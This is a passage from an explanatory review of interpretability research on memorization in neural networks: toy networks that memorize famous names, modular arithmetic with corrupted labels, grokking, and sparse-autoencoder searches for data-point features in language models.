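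The two studies also differ on where memorization happens. Eichin and colleagues found it concentrated in the lower layers, whereas the edit to OLMo-2 worked best in layers 23 to 25. *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels* (2026) proposes that early layers prepare the information for exact recall and later layers turn it into output probabilities, which could reconcile the two findings. The paper's evidence is indirect. Noise disrupts the early layers most, and the probability of the correct token jumps in the late layers for memorized and ordinary text alike. If the proposal is right, damage at either stage would stop recitation, so stopping recitation does not show where the model stores the text.

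### Memorization without a direction for each example

Some networks are small enough for researchers to work out exactly how they memorize. In one task, a network learns a list of eight famous people. It receives a first name and a last name as separate inputs and has to output 1 if both belong to the same person on the list and 0 otherwise.

Six neurons can do this using superposition. Give each person a different three-digit binary code, such as 011. Each neuron stands for one value of one digit, for example "the second digit is 1", and computes

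ReLU(first name matches + last name matches − 1)

where a match counts as 1. The neuron is active only if both names belong to people whose codes have that value. The names of one person agree in all three digits and activate three neurons. Names from two different people have different codes, so they agree in at most two digits and activate at most two neurons. An output threshold of 2.5 separates the cases. The number of neurons grows only with the logarithm of the number of people, and 12 neurons are enough for 64.

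When researchers trained a network with six neurons on the task, only some of the neurons added up evidence for a famous name as described. Others worked in pairs. The network gives each first name a score s and the matching last name the score −s, with different scores for different people. Two neurons then compute ReLU(total) and ReLU(−total), where the total is the sum of the two scores. Both neurons output zero for a famous person, because the total is zero. Any other combination activates one of them, which counts as evidence against the name being famous.

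Two neurons of this kind can memorize any number of people without superposition, as long as no name occurs twice and the weights are precise enough to keep the scores distinct. Every famous name produces the same activations, two zeros, so the network has no direction for any particular person and therefore no data-point features.

The trick works because the task requires only a yes-or-no answer. A network that also had to name the person's sport would need to distinguish between the people, as the six-neuron code does. A language model reciting a passage also has to distinguish it from other passages. Still, the example shows that evidence of memorization is not by itself evidence of data-point features.

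### Rules and exceptions in the same neurons

The rule is easier to separate from the exceptions in modular arithmetic with wrong labels than in text. Liu and Lu recovered the rule of modular addition from two-layer networks trained on heavily corrupted labels by keeping only the strongest frequency in each neuron's weights. Each neuron has 113 weights for one input number, one for each possible value, and a single frequency occupies only two of those 113 dimensions. The rule therefore leaves most of each neuron's weight space free for exceptions, and in this sense the two use separate directions within the same neurons.

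When 80 percent of the labels were wrong, the exceptions were also too numerous to have one neuron each. Half of the 12,769 possible sums were used for training, so there were about 5,100 exceptions, while the widest network in the main experiments had 4,097 neurons. Any of those networks that fitted all the exceptions must have used some neurons for more than one of them. This meets the requirement that data-point features in superposition outnumber neurons, but Liu and Lu did not divide the leftover frequencies into directions for individual examples.

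The networks began to fit the wrong labels slightly before the correct ones, although earlier studies had generally found that networks learn typical examples first. This happened with every optimizer tested, and also in a three-layer network trained on handwritten digits. Liu and Lu used the whole training set at every step, which they think gives each wrong label a stronger influence on training at the start. Transformers train on small batches, so the result may not carry over to them. In the Pythia models, memorization and general learning overlapped. By step 10,000, the billion-parameter model predicted more than 80 percent of the tokens in the passages it would later memorize, at about the time its score on a grammar test levelled off.

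### Effective features during grokking

In grokking, a network memorizes clearly before it generalizes, so researchers can measure its internals before and after the change. Bereska and colleagues trained a small MLP on addition modulo 53 and tracked the number of effective features, their entropy-based count of the directions a sparse autoencoder (SAE) finds. The count dropped sharply at about epoch 60, when the network began to generalize. They interpret this as a change from many superposed features that act as a lookup table to a few that carry out the calculation.

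The drop fits the idea that storing examples takes more features than storing a rule. It does not show that the earlier features represented individual sums, because nobody checked what each one responded to. It also does not show that those features were in superposition, since a network could use many neurons for memorization and fewer for the rule without features overlapping at either stage.

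In another experiment in the same paper, Bereska and colleagues compressed transformers that reverse or sort short sequences into fewer and fewer dimensions. The number of effective features never rose clearly above the number of dimensions, and below a certain width the models failed. They think such tasks keep too many features active at once for superposition to work. The same might be true of modular addition.

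Bereska and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.91 between the number of effective features and the local learning coefficient, the measure of complexity (λ) in the Bayesian analysis of the toy model. Both quantities fell during training, so a high correlation was likely. The more interesting result is that the learning coefficient declined smoothly while the number of effective features fell abruptly. They call these findings exploratory.

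### The search in large language models

No published study has found the toy model's data-point features in a large language model. Such a feature would have to be a direction in the activations that responds to one training example and helps the model reproduce it. Studies of memorized text have so far examined losses, gradients, weights and attention heads, none of which identifies such a direction.

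SAEs search the activations directly, but they could easily miss a feature. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) describes features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model Anthropic released in 2024. The largest SAE had 34 million candidate features for one middle layer, but the researchers think it quite likely that they were still orders of magnitude short of finding all the model's features. They estimate that a complete search would take more computation than training the model did.

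Data-point features would be among the hardest for an SAE to find. An SAE is trained on a sample of text, and a direction that responds to only one passage reduces its error only if the sample includes that passage. Even then, a direction that thousands of passages share reduces the error more. The same comparison determines whether the toy model stores examples or features, and a large sample favours features. Failure to find data-point features with SAEs is therefore weak evidence that these features don't exist.

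A language model might not have a single direction for each passage it has memorized. The toy model reproduces an example all at once from one hidden vector, but a language model generates a passage one token at a time and can use the tokens it has already generated. It could therefore store the passage as a chain of small associations, each linking a few words to the next.

The small transformers that Morris and colleagues trained on random strings would be a good test of the toy account, because the experimenters know every string and how many the model can memorize. One could train two models on datasets that differ in a single string, search for a direction that responds to that string in only one of them, and delete it. If the toy account is right, that model should no longer predict that string but still predict the others. Repeating the search with real text, at dataset sizes on both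 sides of the peak in test loss, would show whether general directions replace such directions where test loss begins to fall again.
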